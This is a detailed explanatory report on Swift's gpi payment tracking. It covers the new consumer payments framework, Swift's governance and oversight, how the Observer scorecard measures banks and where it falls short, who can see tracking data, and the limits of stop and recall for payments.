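The first two go well beyond gpi, whose members only have to disclose what they deduct. They bring back the promise of predictable fees that Swift had dropped from gpi by 2018.

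Swift's *A new standard for cross-border consumer-originated payments* describes two roles for banks in the framework. The originating bank tells the customer the price and shows the payment's progress. A "gateway" bank takes the payment into the destination country and provides confirmation of credit. This seems to make it easier to start small, since a route can open with one willing bank on each side of the border, without every bank in the destination country signing up.

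Gateway banks can also make money from the role. *Citi Fast Tracks Pounds, Rupees, and Aussie Dollars via Swift* (Noto, 2026) reports that Citi, one of the gateways, offers other banks access to the instant payment systems of Britain, India and Australia through a single account. Swift also faces competition again. *Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase join new Swift framework* (Adams, 2026) describes the framework as an alternative to stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar. Governments are adding pressure through the G20 group of large economies, which has set targets for faster and cheaper cross-border payments by 2027.

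In March 2026 more than 50 banks supported the framework, and over 25 of them planned to go live by the end of June, according to Treasury Today's *Swift accelerates transformation of consumer payments as banks roll out new framework* (2026), which reprints Swift's press release. They roughly kept to that plan. Swift's *A better cross-border payment experience is here* (2026), dated 22 July, reports that 26 institutions had started in the past month, on 25 routes between 17 countries. By November more than 30 were live on over 40 routes between 19 countries, and more than 100 had committed to joining them.

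About a third of the committed banks were processing payments under the framework five months after it started. There was a similar gap with Swift Go, a voluntary service for small payments that Swift launched in July 2021. Over 100 banks had signed up by the end of that year but only 11 were live, according to Swift's *Annual Review 2021*. A year later, Swift (2022) announced that more than 500 had signed up, without saying in the same sentence how many were using it. Swift Go also promised predictable fees and tracking to consumers and small firms. Swift needed a new framework for the same customers in 2025, which suggests that sign-ups alone had not made predictable fees and tracking normal.

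The first payments under the new framework were quick. Swift cites 23 seconds from Australia to Spain, 37 seconds from Australia to India and a minute from China to the United States. *Bankenschelte von Swift* (2026), a report on Swift's November figures in the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, adds 15 seconds from Turkey to Spain. But Swift chose these examples, and it presents the 23 seconds as the fastest time on that route. They show how fast the participating banks can be, but a customer would also need to know how long the slower payments took.

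The November list of participants names banks in Brazil, Australia, India, Britain and several other countries as senders, but none in the United States or Canada. Citi, J.P. Morgan, Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto Dominion appear only as gateways, which don't have to quote the customer a price. Swift says the list is incomplete, and Bank of America, which Adams reported as joining in August, is not on it. If the full list shows the same pattern, North American banks have so far volunteered for the receiving side but haven't promised a fixed price upfront, which US banks were resisting in 2019.

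Swift describes the framework's rules as enforceable, but when it announced them in September 2025, it and the banks had not yet decided how to enforce them.

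## Who writes the rules, and what happens to a bank that breaks them?

Swift had already dealt with enforcement when it launched gpi. The members promised each other same-day use of funds, disclosed fees, tracking and unaltered invoice details. Swift uses the Observer, a monthly scorecard, to check that they keep these promises. It calculates the scores from the Tracker's records and shows them to the members. The main penalty Swift has described publicly is that a bank's peers can eventually see it is failing to keep its promises.

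Swift is in an awkward position as an examiner because banks own it, and many of the institutions it scores are both its shareholders and its customers.

### Owners and votes

Swift is a Belgian cooperative based in La Hulpe, near Brussels. It had more than 2,300 shareholders in early 2025, according to the Belgian parliamentary report *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025). That is far fewer than the roughly 12,000 institutions on its network, partly because a bank can register its subsidiaries under its own shareholding. A bank can also use Swift without owning shares.

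Each paid share carries one vote. At least every three years, Swift redistributes the shares according to how much each institution paid for messaging in the previous year. A bank that pays twice as much as another therefore gets about twice as many votes.

Shareholders approve the accounts and appoint the board by a simple majority. They need three quarters of the votes cast to change the by-laws or the criteria for who may become a user, so a group with slightly more than a quarter can block either change. Until 2026 a single Board of Directors governed Swift, and Swift matched the board's composition to the use of the network. An executive of J.P. Morgan chaired the board.

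Swift has since moved to a two-tier structure, in which a supervisory board oversees the board that manages the company. It announced the supervisory board's 15 members in October 2026, in *Swift Announces New Supervisory Board Members*. Most represent shareholders, but independent directors are to chair the committees on nominations, audit, risk and technology, according to Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations*. Shareholders had approved the members in June, but a regulator also had to approve the appointments. Belgium had by then changed the law on how central banks oversee Swift.

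### What the central banks can compel

Swift only carries messages, so the rules for banks and payment systems do not apply to it. But central banks have overseen it since 1998 because many payment systems depend on it. The National Bank of Belgium leads this oversight because Swift is a Belgian company. It works with the European Central Bank and the central banks of the other G10 countries.

Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, an article by the National Bank's head of Swift oversight, describes how Swift's overseers divide the work. A technical group does the fieldwork, a more senior group makes the decisions, and an executive group takes the conclusions to Swift's board. A wider forum includes other large central banks.

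For most of this time the overseers could only make recommendations, which Swift had no legal duty to follow. They set out what they expected of Swift on risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users, and relied on what Swift and the central banks call moral suasion. They did not license Swift or certify its services. Their recommendations still had influence because several of these central banks also supervise Swift's shareholders.

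Koen Van den Heuvel, the member of parliament who proposed the new law, argued in *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024) that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some parts of the financial system. The overseers took a milder view and wanted to keep the existing arrangement, with parts of it written into law as a "legal backstop", according to Financial Forum.

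Belgium's parliament passed the law in April 2025. It lets the National Bank enforce requirements on Swift for governance, operational risk and cyber security, according to *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, an article by Vincent Versluys of the National Bank. The bank can also demand any Swift data it considers relevant to its oversight. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Artikelen aangenomen in eerste lezing* (2025), the bill as it stood after its first reading, covers messaging providers based in Belgium that handle at least a billion financial messages a year, averaged over three years. Swift was the only company expected to qualify. The requirements apply in full once the National Bank formally designates Swift, a step planned for 2026.

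These powers affect gpi only indirectly. The bill's definition of messaging includes closely related services, which probably include the Tracker, so the National Bank could require Swift to keep the Tracker secure and running. But the bill regulates the messaging provider, not the banks that use it. A gpi bank that holds a payment for a week or conceals a fee breaks a promise to the other members, and the overseers' stated aims do not include enforcing such promises.

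### A promise to every other member

Those promises are in the gpi rulebooks, which Swift describes as multilateral service level agreements. A service level agreement is a contract in which a supplier commits to a measurable standard, such as finishing a task the same day. It normally has two parties, but each bank that joins gpi makes the commitment to all the others.

This gives the banks at opposite ends of a chain an agreement with each other, even if neither has an account with the other. Otherwise, the 150 banks that had signed up by March 2018 would have needed 11,175 separate contracts to cover every pair (150 × 149 / 2).

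Any supervised financial institution, meaning one that an authority licenses and checks for continued compliance with legal conditions, can join if it agrees to the rules. Members know that an authority has vetted even a bank they have never dealt with, although that authority may not care how quickly the bank handles gpi payments.

Swift writes the rules with banks. It developed the original ones in workshops with 15 large banks, and later additions in a similar way. In 2018, for example, Swift and a group of banks, mostly from the Asia-Pacific region, drafted extra rules to make gpi payments faster. Under these rules, a bank would process payments 23 hours a day, five days a week, and report to the Tracker within 60 seconds of receiving an instruction. Swift planned to pilot the service before deciding whether to offer it more widely.

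Swift does not list service rules among the subjects for its shareholders' meetings. In 2018 it told members that planned services still needed approval under its "governance principles", but did not explain who gives that approval. Whatever the formal procedure, large banks have the most influence, since they supplied the first drafts of the rules and hold the most shareholder votes.

Other members have to accept the result. In November 2018 Swift added services for cover payments and for stopping a payment, and required every bank already live on gpi to support both. A bank that had joined in 2017 to track customer payments thus took on duties that were not in the original agreement.

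### The four measures

According to Swift's *Observer Insights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, published in 2018, Swift originally compiled the scorecard by checking up to four things about every gpi payment a bank had received over the Swift network.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Who is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The bank forwards the payment, or reports its status, by the deadline | Intermediary and beneficiary banks |
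| Traceability | The bank forwards the payment or reports its status, even if late | Intermediary and beneficiary banks |
| Disclosed deductions | The bank adds an entry to the list of fees or, if the payer covers all charges, takes nothing from the payment | Intermediary and beneficiary banks |
| Unaltered remittance information | The text about the invoice leaves the bank exactly as it arrived | Intermediary banks |

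Swift didn't measure the originating bank on any of these, because the promises concern what happens to a payment after that bank has made it. The Observer therefore didn't check whether the originating bank told its customer anything it had learned from the Tracker.

A bank's deadline for handling a payment depended on its own cut-off time for the currency, which it published in a directory for gpi members. The bank had until midnight local time that day if the payment arrived before the cut-off, and until midnight on the next business day if it arrived later.

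For each measure, Swift divided the number of successes by the number of payments it had checked. Swift and the members had agreed on a target of 90%. To combine a bank's results into a single figure, the gpi quality index, Swift took the plain average of the measures for each role, then weighted the roles by the number of payments the bank had handled in each.

The FAQ gives an example of a bank with 1,000 payments in a month:

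| Role | Payments | Speed | Traceability | Deductions | Remittance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originating bank | 200 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Intermediary bank | 300 | 80% | 92% | 95% | 85% | 88% |
| Beneficiary bank | 500 | 90% | 92% | 95% | – | 92.3% |

The 200 payments it originated drop out, which leaves 800:

(300 × 88% + 500 × 92.3%) / 800 = 90.7%

The bank passes because its better results as a beneficiary bank made up for its results as an intermediary, where it missed the deadline for one payment in five and altered the remittance text in about one in seven. If it had handled 500 payments as an intermediary and 300 as a beneficiary bank, with the same percentages, its index would have been 89.6% and it would have failed. The result therefore depends on the bank's mix of business as well as its service quality.

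Averaging also lets a bank offset a low speed score with high scores on other measures. An intermediary with perfect results on its other three measures could pass with a speed score just above 60%. A beneficiary bank with perfect results on its other two would need a little over 70%.

The totals hid other weaknesses. Swift gave one score to each eight-character bank code, which can cover many branches, so a good branch could compensate for a bad one. It also weighted every payment equally, so a $50 transfer counted as much as one for $50 million.

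### How a slow bank could get full marks

For the speed measure, Swift checked whether banks reported a status in time, "not whether they actually confirmed credit", according to its FAQ. If a beneficiary bank reported before midnight that a payment was pending, Swift counted the payment as on time, even if the supplier did not yet have the money. The same report also met the traceability requirement.

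The fee measure had a similar gap. When the recipient bore some or all of the charges, Swift counted the entries in the list of fees and expected one from each bank, but it did not check the amounts for this measure. A bank whose software could not supply the actual fee was supposed to enter zero, and Swift counted that as disclosure.

A beneficiary bank could hold every payment for four days, report each one as pending on the first evening, then deduct $25 and enter a fee of zero. It would still score 100% on speed, traceability and disclosed deductions. There is no sign that any bank did this systematically, but the index could not have distinguished such a bank from one that paid its customers within minutes and disclosed all its deductions.

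Banks also had some control over what Swift measured. If a bank published no cut-off time for a currency, Swift left its payments in that currency out of the calculation. A bank could instead publish an early cut-off. If the cut-off was noon, the bank could report late on Monday on a payment that arrived at 12:05 on Friday and still be on time. A bank that needed an extra day or two to credit a currency could publish that too, and Swift extended the deadline.

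The score was more lenient than the rulebook in two other ways. The rulebook required intermediaries to forward payments immediately, but Swift had no agreed way to measure "immediately" and accepted anything before the end of the day. The rulebook also forbade intermediaries to change the charging instruction, for example from OUR (the payer covers all fees) to shared charges. Swift counted these changes but left those payments out of the fee measure, so the breach did not lower a bank's score.

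Swift was much stricter about the remittance text. It compared fingerprints of the text before and after an intermediary handled it, so a single extra space or changed capital letter counted as a failure. An intermediary could lose more marks for tidying up an invoice reference than for forwarding the payment eight hours late. Swift planned to relax this rule later.

### Why allow it?

Most of these allowances are reasonable, because a beneficiary bank often has to wait for somebody else before it can credit a payment. In South Africa, according to the FAQ, banks had to contact the recipient about every cross-border payment before booking it, and the recipient had more than ten days to reply. If Swift had counted only credited payments, South African banks would have failed however well they worked.

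A pending report is also useful because it shows the originating bank why the payment is stuck. A stricter measure might have discouraged banks from reporting problems. It might also have tempted them to reject awkward payments, because Swift did not score a bank on payments it rejected.

The zero in the fee field kept the list complete, with one entry for each bank, while members updated their software. Another bank could still notice the fee because the Tracker also received the amounts, such as $100 going in and only $75 coming out.

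A bank that left a currency out of the directory put itself at a disadvantage, because other members reported a payment sent to it in that currency much as they would one sent to a bank outside gpi, with no further updates expected. An early cut-off time was at least public, so other members could see it before they chose a route.

Combining all of this into one number is the hardest choice to justify. Swift could have reported separately how often a bank credited customers the same day and how often it explained a delay. It gave members figures on processing times, but labelled them "insights" and kept them out of the index. Banks could find slow partners by studying those figures, but not from the green or red status alone.

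### What a failing bank risked

Swift marked a bank orange if it missed the target in a given month, and at first only that bank could see the rating. After six consecutive months below the target, Swift marked the bank red, which all members could see. Swift updated the scores in the middle of the following month, so a bank that began failing in January would not appear in red until mid-July.

One good month restarted the count, so a bank could fail for five months, pass for one and fail for another five without the other members ever seeing it in red. This might have protected a bank with a temporary problem, such as a difficult software change, but it also protected a bank that failed most months.

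The bank's direct partners could find out sooner, because the Observer let a member examine how the next bank in the chain had handled that member's payments. Exposure to the whole membership therefore mattered most for a bank's reputation among institutions that did not deal with it directly, including any considering it as a correspondent.

Swift suggests on its current product page, *gpi Observer Insights*, that members use the scores in discussions with their correspondents and when choosing payment routes. Losing business is a real threat to an intermediary, since another bank can often take its place. It is a weaker threat to a beneficiary bank, because the supplier chose that bank and anyone paying the supplier has to send the money there.

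The supplier could move its account, but it can't see the score. Access to the Observer comes with gpi membership, which is open only to financial institutions. A public score would have shown company treasurers which banks to avoid, but it might have made banks less willing to join.

Neither the FAQ nor the product page mentions a fine, suspension or expulsion from gpi for a low score. The rulebooks may provide for these penalties, but Swift keeps its detailed service documents in a handbook and a members' area. Swift can enforce its other rules more firmly, by rejecting messages without a UETR or limiting some banks' searches when they neglect confirmations. Shareholders must comply with Swift's by-laws and corporate rules to vote at its meetings, but Swift does not link this condition to gpi scores. Its public documents do not record how many banks' scores have turned red or name any bank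 that it has punished for breaking the gpi rules.

Since 2018, the Observer has expanded to cover optional gpi services and the duty to confirm payments. Swift had also planned to add measures for cover payments, including one to check that originating banks sent the cover by the date the customer's payment was due to settle. Swift must also have rewritten the original checks, because they relied on the MT format, which banks stopped using for payment instructions in November 2025. The product page doesn't list a current threshold for the index.

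The confirmation figures are the best evidence of how well exposure to peers worked, and they are not encouraging. Swift's trial period for the scores ended in December 2017, but in mid-2020 banks were still confirming only 56% of gpi payments by value. Many banks may have been rated green anyway, because pending reports counted and the index ignored the size of payments, or many may have been rated red and accepted it. Confirmations rose sharply later that year, as Swift made them compulsory. Banks could not see each other's ratings for the new duty until months later, although some may have acted in anticipation of the exposure.

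## Who can see what in the shared record?

gpi members can see how well another bank keeps the rules, but they can't look up its payments. Swift shows a payment's record only to the institutions that handle the payment, and they don't all get the same details.

Swift has described this limit in similar terms for years. When it extended tracking to messages from banks outside gpi in 2018, it offered members a view of transactions "they are party to". Banks can now build Swift's Frontend Tracker into their own apps, but an institution can use it to view a payment only if the Tracker identifies that institution as part of the transaction. Swift's data protection policy (2025) limits routine disclosure to organisations that send or receive the message and take part in the transaction.

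A bank outside the payment chain can't use a UETR to see the payment, whereas anybody with a parcel number can type it into the courier's website. If an importer emails the UETR to a supplier as proof of payment, the supplier's bank can look it up because that bank is in the chain.

### Field by field

Banks learn some details from the Tracker and others from the payment message. Customer names and invoice details are in the message, so an intermediary bank sees them without consulting the Tracker. The table covers both sources and assumes that every bank in the chain belongs to gpi.

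| Who | Status | Banks in the chain | Fees | Exchange rate | Customer names | Remittance text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originating bank | Yes | Yes | Every bank's | Yes | Yes, in its own instruction | Yes, in its own instruction |
| Intermediary bank | Yes | Yes | Its own and those in the message it receives | Its own and any in the message | Yes, in the message | Yes, in the message |
| Beneficiary bank | Yes | Yes | Every bank's | Yes | In the message, or earlier with inbound tracking | In the message, or earlier with inbound tracking |
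| Corporate customer | Through its bank | Through its bank | If its bank passes them on | If its bank passes it on | Its own and its trading partner's | Yes, as payer or payee |
| Unrelated member | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swift | Yes | Yes | If banks report them | If banks report it | In the messages it carries | In the messages it carries |
| Central bank | Aggregated | Aggregated | Aggregated | Aggregated | Only with a legal power | Only with a legal power |

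The Tracker gives the full list of fees only to the first and last banks, according to Swift. An intermediary can still read the fees that earlier banks entered in the message. In the example of the $100,000 payment, Bank C can see that B took $20, but B can't see C's $15 in the message because C deducted it after B had sent the payment on. Swift does not give a reason for the restriction, but it may be that intermediary banks would rather not show competitors their prices.

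A company gets its tracking data from its own bank and, according to Swift, can ask about a single UETR or about all its payments whose status changed in a given period.

The last row describes a central bank that oversees Swift or studies payments. A central bank that runs a domestic payment system can also see the contents of the messages it processes there.

### How long the records last, and who answers for them

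Swift stores messages on FIN, its messaging service, for up to 124 days, which lets banks recover their data after a disaster or check it in a dispute. Swift's public policy gives no such figure for Tracker records, only a general rule that Swift deletes message data when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose.

Some related records last longer. According to Swift, in 2018 the Observer held results for the current and previous years, and a bank could export the UETRs of payments that had failed a test. A bank may therefore have been able to find a payment's UETR in the Observer after Swift had deleted the message.

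Swift's *Data protection policies* confirms that the data protection policy covers gpi tracking. The policy treats Swift and the banks as joint controllers, a term in EU data protection law for organisations that decide together why and how to use personal data. The banks deal with the people whose data they send, including by telling them how Swift uses it and answering their requests to see or correct it. Swift secures its own systems and informs the banks and the Belgian data protection authority of any breach it is legally required to report, within 72 hours where possible. Each organisation is liable only for its own failures.

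If a self-employed translator asks Swift for its records about a payment from a foreign client, Swift will refer the translator to their bank. On its privacy page, Swift says it has no relationship with banks' customers and cannot search their messages for a particular person. This division is practical because the bank knows its customer and can check who is asking, but it means the translator depends on the bank for information from a system the bank does not run.

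The policy counts the UETR itself as personal data. The code is random, but the record attached to it can concern an identifiable person.

Swift is solely responsible for the data it uses for statistics and product development, including pseudonymised account statistics, which nobody can link to a person without extra information. Helaba's *Data protection information on SWIFT-Transaction processing service* (2024), a notice from a German bank to its customers, says that Swift keeps this data for 13 months in the EU and Switzerland, partly to detect fraud. Customers can object by writing to Swift, but they must give their names and account numbers so that Swift can find the data.

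### Checking a text without keeping it

To detect changes in remittance text for the Observer, Swift used fingerprints called hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change almost always gives a different one, so Swift could check for changes by comparing hashes, without keeping the texts in the scorecard.

A toy version shows how this works. Computers represent each character as a number: I is 73, N is 78, V is 86, a space is 32, 7 is 55 and 2 is 50. To hash the text "INV 72", multiply each number by the character's position, add up the results and keep the last three digits:

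73×1 + 78×2 + 86×3 + 32×4 + 55×5 + 50×6 = 1,190, which gives 190

If the intermediary's software adds a space at the end, the sum grows by 32 × 7 to 1,414 and the hash becomes 414. If it changes "INV" to "Inv", the hash is 350. Neither matches 190, so Swift would record that the intermediary had altered the text. Anyone who had only the hashes 190 and 414 would know that the text had changed, but not what it said or how it had changed. The bank would have to compare its own copies of the two messages to find the cause.

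Many different texts give 190 in this toy version. A proper hash is much longer, so accidental matches are extremely unlikely, and nobody can work back to the text by simple arithmetic. Swift does not say which method it used.

At the time, even one added space was enough to fail Swift's test. Swift planned to relax the test, and could do so by removing spaces and capitalising every letter before calculating the hash, so that all three versions became "INV72".

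A hash protects a predictable text less well than an unpredictable one. If somebody knows that the text is "INV" followed by a four-digit number, they can use a computer to hash all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly and find the match. Adding a secret value to the text before hashing would prevent this, as long as the value stayed secret.

In its FAQ on the Observer, Swift says it does not store remittance information. That can only be true of the scorecard, because Swift also keeps the messages containing this text for up to 124 days. Still, by using the hash, Swift avoided putting a second copy of the text in a database with a longer history.

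### What the customer's bank can leave out

In 2018 Swift ran a pilot to give companies tracking reports in one standard format, whichever bank they used. The Tracker sent the originating bank a report in two parts. The bank had to pass the first part on to its customer unchanged, but it could remove the second, which contained the exchange rate, the fees and the charging instruction for each bank in the chain.

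A bank might have good reason to remove the details. For example, its prices with its correspondents may be confidential. But it might also not want customers to see how much it or a partner earns from converting their money.

Customers can sometimes work out the total cost even with these details removed. The Frontend Tracker shows them the amount sent and the amount credited. The importer who sent $100,000 could see that the supplier received $99,965 and work out that the banks deducted $35, but not how they divided it.

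If a bank converts the money on the way, the customer learns much less from the two amounts. Suppose a company sends $10,000 and its supplier receives €9,000. The bank might have converted the money at €0.90 to the dollar and charged nothing. Or it might have used a rate of €0.91, which gives €9,100, and then deducted €100. The company can't tell which without the details that its bank is free to remove.

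Some providers pass on more information. Wise's lookup service, for example, shows the exchange rate applied at each step and any charges that banks deducted, according to its documentation, *GPI Tracking*. Customers of different providers can therefore get quite different information from the same Tracker.

### Names before the payment arrives

At first the Tracker held no customer names. A gpi bank could see that a payment was coming, but had to wait for the payment message to learn which customer would receive it. A supplier who wanted to follow an incoming payment had to get the UETR from the payer and ask its own bank to look it up.

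In July 2018 Swift proposed to change this. As soon as the first bank sent a payment message with a new UETR, the Tracker would copy the customer details from it. The payee's bank, as named in the message, could then retrieve those details before the payment arrived.

The proposal would not usually have given the names to anyone new, since the beneficiary bank gets them anyway if the payment arrives. But if a payment never arrived, for example because an intermediary rejected it or the payer named the wrong bank, a bank could have learned about a transaction it would otherwise never have seen. Swift would have held the names in the Tracker as well as in the stored messages.

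Swift went ahead with the idea and extended it, and by autumn 2019 it was testing "inbound tracking" with banks and with companies such as Alibaba and General Electric. Marc Delbaere, who ran Swift's business with companies, explained in GTR's *Swift pilots inbound payments tracking* that sending information about a payment is much easier than processing the payment, which has to pass through filters and liquidity checks at each bank. The information can therefore bypass the chain of banks and reach the payee before the payment does.

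The 2018 proposal was about what the beneficiary bank could see. The service Swift described in *Reaping the benefits of inbound payments tracking* (2020) also notified the payee as soon as the payer's bank started the payment. The notice could include the remittance information, the fees and the payment's route. Nokia's head of cash management wanted the remittance text and the amount before fees, so the company could match payments to invoices with less manual work. By then 13 companies and 19 banks had taken part in the project, and Swift planned a general release for October 2020. Swift's *What is Inbound Tracking?* now presents the service as part of its gpi offer for companies.

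According to Swift, banks can limit these notifications to a list of customers or to certain transactions. The service can also reveal fees that the payer's bank has not disclosed to its own customer. If the supplier receives the full list of fees, it can tell the importer.

### What Swift and researchers can learn from the whole

The Tracker also lets Swift study payments in bulk. Swift includes aggregated statistics in the products it sells to banks, so a member can learn about payment patterns without seeing other banks' individual payments. Under the data protection policy, regulators and payment system operators may request aggregated data for legitimate collective purposes.

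Nilsson and colleagues used data from the Observer to study how fast payments travel. They came from the CPMI's secretariat, the Bank of England, the National Bank of Belgium and Swift, and needed Swift's permission to publish the data. Outside researchers would also depend on Swift to check the results against the same records.

Data without customer names can still reveal a lot about banks. Nilsson and colleagues estimated a beneficiary bank's working hours from the timing of its confirmations alone, by looking for hours in which it confirmed no payments.

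Aggregation also protects payments less well on quiet routes, where an average over a handful of payments could reveal a single company's business. The study covered 20 million payments and more than 57,000 possible routes. The 20 busiest routes carried 15% of the payments, which leaves an average of about 300 for each of the others, and many must have carried far fewer. The study reduced the risk of exposing individual companies by publishing most of its results for whole countries or regions.

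### When a government demands the data

Swift can decide which banks see a payment, but it can't refuse a government that has a legal right to the data. This is the main objection to keeping records in one place. Investigators following a payment through four banks might need four requests under four countries' laws. If one organisation holds data from all four banks, a single request may be enough.

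After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began using subpoenas (compulsory legal demands) to obtain Swift payment messages for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Swift kept copies of messages at a centre in the United States, so the Treasury could subpoena them even when the banks and customers were in Europe. The New York Times revealed the programme on 23 June 2006.

Swift replied the same day that it had complied with the law. But in an opinion of 22 November 2006, European data protection regulators found that Swift's messaging service did not meet almost any of the requirements of EU data protection law they examined, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulators Fast to Condemn SWIFT*. Francis Vanbever, Swift's finance chief, told Bank Systems & Technology that a global company was "stuck between the need to fight terror and the right to data privacy". He argued that only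 a framework agreed between the EU and the United States could resolve the conflict.

Swift also changed where it kept the data. In October 2007 its board approved a new system with separate European and transatlantic zones. Messages between two European banks would stay in Europe, so a subpoena for data held in the United States could not cover them. In December 2008 the Belgian data protection authority issued a decision that, according to Swift, confirmed its compliance with the law. The decision also set out which duties belonged to Swift and which to the banks. Swift's current policy, including its rules for gpi tracking, builds on that division.

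The US Treasury now needed the EU's agreement to get messages stored only in Europe. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal in February 2010 but approved a revised one that July. Under the revised deal, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each US request before Swift hands over data from its European centre. Swift says that the Treasury may use the data only to fight terrorism, and that the programme is subject to audits and regular reviews.

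The Treasury can still subpoena data that Swift stores in the United States, despite the agreement. Swift stores messages between the two zones in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so the Treasury could demand the message for a payment from the grocer in Philadelphia to the mustard supplier in Cologne.

The dispute was about payment messages and began more than ten years before gpi. Swift's privacy page doesn't say whether any authority has asked for Tracker records. But the current policy covers gpi tracking and allows disclosure when an authority makes an enforceable request, so the same objection applies to the Tracker.

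The messages already contain the customers' names, so the Tracker would mainly give an investigator confirmations, such as when the supplier received the money, and the order of the payment's steps. An investigator who had the messages could now join them by their UETR even without the Tracker.

The zones and the agreement with the EU restrict which data a government can demand and how. Deleting data early gives stronger protection, because Swift cannot hand over records it no longer has. Banks and their customers know that Swift keeps FIN messages for at most 124 days, but they have no published limit for the Tracker.

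## Can a bank that sees a problem stop the payment?

Tracking alone does not let a bank stop a payment. In the example of the $100,000 payment, Bank A can see that Bank C has the money, but C acts on the instruction it received from B. To stop the payment, A needs C to hold it or Swift to prevent C from passing it on. In November 2018 Swift gave gpi members a procedure for both, called stop and recall.

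### Chasing the payment

Before that, a request to cancel a payment went from bank to bank, like enquiries about missing payments. Swift called the process "mostly unsuccessful" at catching up with the money.

The cancellation request was slow because people handled it, while software handled the payment. Suppose A sends the payment at 10:00 and B and C each take a minute to forward it, so it reaches D by 10:02. A requests a cancellation at 11:00, and staff at B and C each take two hours to process the request. It reaches D at 15:00, almost five hours after the payment.

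With stop and recall, A sends the request to the Tracker, which can deliver it to D shortly after 11:00. That saves four hours, but by then D has had the payment for almost an hour.

### Freezing a payment by its UETR

Now suppose the payment is still at C, which is holding it for a sanctions check, when the importer discovers that the invoice was a forgery. Swift's 2018 rules set out these steps:

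1. Bank A sends the Tracker a request containing the payment's UETR, a reason and the service code 002. It can use a message, an API or the manual screen.
2. The Tracker checks the request, adds the UETR to a network cancellation list and sends the request to C, the last bank known to have the payment.
3. If C tries to forward the payment, Swift rejects the message with an error code, which tells C that another gpi user has asked for a cancellation.
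4. C answers that the request is pending, that it has cancelled the payment or that it refuses to. The Tracker passes the answer on to A.
5. Swift keeps the block in place until C gives a final answer. If C refuses, it can then send the payment to D.

Bank A can therefore freeze the payment, but only C can cancel it. This gives an honest supplier some protection against a customer who receives the goods and then tries to get the money back by reporting a mistake. The supplier may still have to wait for its money while C decides.

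### What the block can catch

Swift can block a payment only by rejecting a message, so the block works only if a bank still has to forward the payment over Swift.

| Where the payment is | Can Swift block it? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| At an intermediary that will forward it over Swift | Yes | The intermediary, which decides whether to cancel |
| At an intermediary that will forward it over another network | No | The intermediary, which has to hold it in its own system |
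| At the beneficiary bank, before credit | No | The beneficiary bank, which has to hold the credit |
| In the customer's account | No | The beneficiary bank, often with the customer's consent |

Most chains have only one or two intermediaries, so there are few messages to reject. If A has an account relationship with D, it can pay D directly with a single message. In a cover payment, A also sends the instruction straight to D in one message, while the money travels separately. Stop and recall does not yet apply to the covering payment, according to the consultancy RedCompass Labs' *Your guide to ISO 20022 exceptions and investigations* (updated November 2026).

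A stop and recall request may also be unable to reach some of the banks handling a payment. Qodex's *Get parties in a payment transaction*, a copy of Swift's technical documentation, describes a function that lists those banks and shows whether a request can reach each one. In the sample response, a request can't reach the first bank listed. The sample is made up, so it doesn't show how common this is, but a bank evidently has to check which banks a request can reach.

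Once D has credited the supplier, A can only ask for the money back. Swift's rules left the return of the money to "existing market practice". A bank generally can't take money out of a customer's account just because a foreign bank asks, and often needs the customer's permission. RedCompass Labs lists requests for this permission, known as debit authority, as a type of investigation.

Recall after credit is better suited to mistakes than to fraud. A supplier accidentally paid twice may well agree to return the money, but a thief won't, and may already have emptied the account. The procedure still helps A by sending the request to the right bank, with a clear reason and a deadline for the answer.

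### Forty seconds and ten days

Half of payments over Swift now reach the recipient institution within 40 seconds, and three quarters within ten minutes, according to Swift's press release *Spotlight on Speed* (2026). If A requested a stop ten minutes after sending a typical payment, there would be about a three in four chance that the payment had already arrived, leaving Swift no message to reject.

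Few payers discover a problem within ten minutes. A company that has paid a forged invoice may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money. The automatic block is therefore mainly useful for payments already delayed for another reason, such as C's sanctions check. If banks hold suspicious payments more often than others, the block might work better against fraud than these averages suggest.

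The bank that receives the request has much longer than 40 seconds to decide. Under the 2018 rules, it had to respond the same business day if the request arrived before its cut-off time, but it could answer "pending" and then take up to ten calendar days to agree or refuse.

The long deadline does little harm to the payer if C has the payment, because Swift won't let C forward it in the meantime. The deadline is much riskier if D has the payment, because D can credit the supplier on its own books without sending a payment message for Swift to reject. If D's staff answer "pending" but nobody stops its software from crediting the supplier, the money can be gone before they decide.

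For this service, Swift planned to score banks on whether they responded the same day and gave a final answer within ten days. A refusal would count as much as a cancellation, so a bank could have refused every request and still received full marks.

### Does a slow last mile leave time to act?

On average, a payment spends 80% of its journey time in the last mile, between reaching the beneficiary bank and being credited to the customer's account. IT Finanzmagazin reports that Swift examined 40 receiving countries and found that the last mile took a median of around an hour in a third of them. In 2024 only 43% of payments over Swift reached the customer's account within an hour, according to Finextra.

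This seems to give D time to stop many payments. But whether D can use that time depends on why the payment is waiting.

Swift warns that a payment arriving outside business hours may not reach the customer until the next working day. Suppose a payment arrives at bank D at 18:00 on Friday, and D's software credits it at 9:00 on Monday. D has 63 hours to stop the payment, but if the employees who read stop requests also start at 9:00 on Monday, they will be too late. If D's software holds a payment as soon as a stop request arrives, a request received at any time in those 63 hours can prevent the credit.

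Treasury News Network notes that risk controls can also put a payment in a queue for review. A stop request is most useful at this point, because an employee is already deciding whether to release the money and the request gives them a reason not to. The same is true when D is waiting for a document from its customer.

Banks often have little time to stop a payment. In 2019, Swift reported that banks credited 40% of gpi payments within five minutes and half within 30 minutes. Some payments under the new retail framework reach the customer in less than a minute, too fast for an employee to realistically intervene.

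Faster crediting therefore leaves less time to stop a payment, but the loss is smaller than the averages suggest. A bank loses nothing by removing a weekend's wait during which nobody would have read a request to stop the payment. Removing a wait for human review is riskier, unless the bank automates the hold or does its checks earlier.

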